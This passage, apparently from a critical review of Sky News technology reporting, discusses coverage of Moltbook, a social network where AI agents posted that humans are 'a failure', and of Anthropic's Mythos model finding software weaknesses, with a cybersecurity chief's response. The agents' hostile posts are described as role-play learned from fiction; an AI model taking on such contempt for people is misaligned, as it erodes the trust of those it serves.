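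Earlier that month Sky had covered Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one popular post called humans "a failure". The stored copy of *Artificial intelligences now have their own social network* has no byline, though a "Read more from Rowland Manthorpe" link suggests that he wrote it. The writer sensibly explained that the posts were strange because the agents had learned from science fiction and Reddit, and were playing the part of AIs on a site like Reddit. The article ended more speculatively, suggesting that very advanced AI might emerge from a group of agents in the same way, "silly and stupid... and then suddenly very serious". Odd conversations are poor evidence for that, since they don't show that the agents could work together towards a goal.

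The latest bylined report found, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026), is from 22 April. Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was much better than earlier ones at finding weaknesses in software, and had shared it only with selected organisations. Manthorpe interviewed Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, who called such models "warning shots" and said organisations had to install critical security updates within minutes, not the days once advised. But Horne did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the models were exposing more weaknesses without finding new kinds of attack. This is only limited reassurance, since known kinds of attack can still harm a hospital with an unpatched computer.

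Manthorpe reported that AISI had independently confirmed Anthropic's assessment, which gave him the second source that *Bigger than COVID?* lacked. He did not discuss Anthropic's commercial interest in calling its own product too powerful to release. Vickers (2026) wrote in *Mythos And AI Hacking* that most informed observers saw the decision to withhold it as part marketing and part responsibility. By 10 June, seven weeks after Manthorpe's report, Anthropic had made a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards generally available, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).
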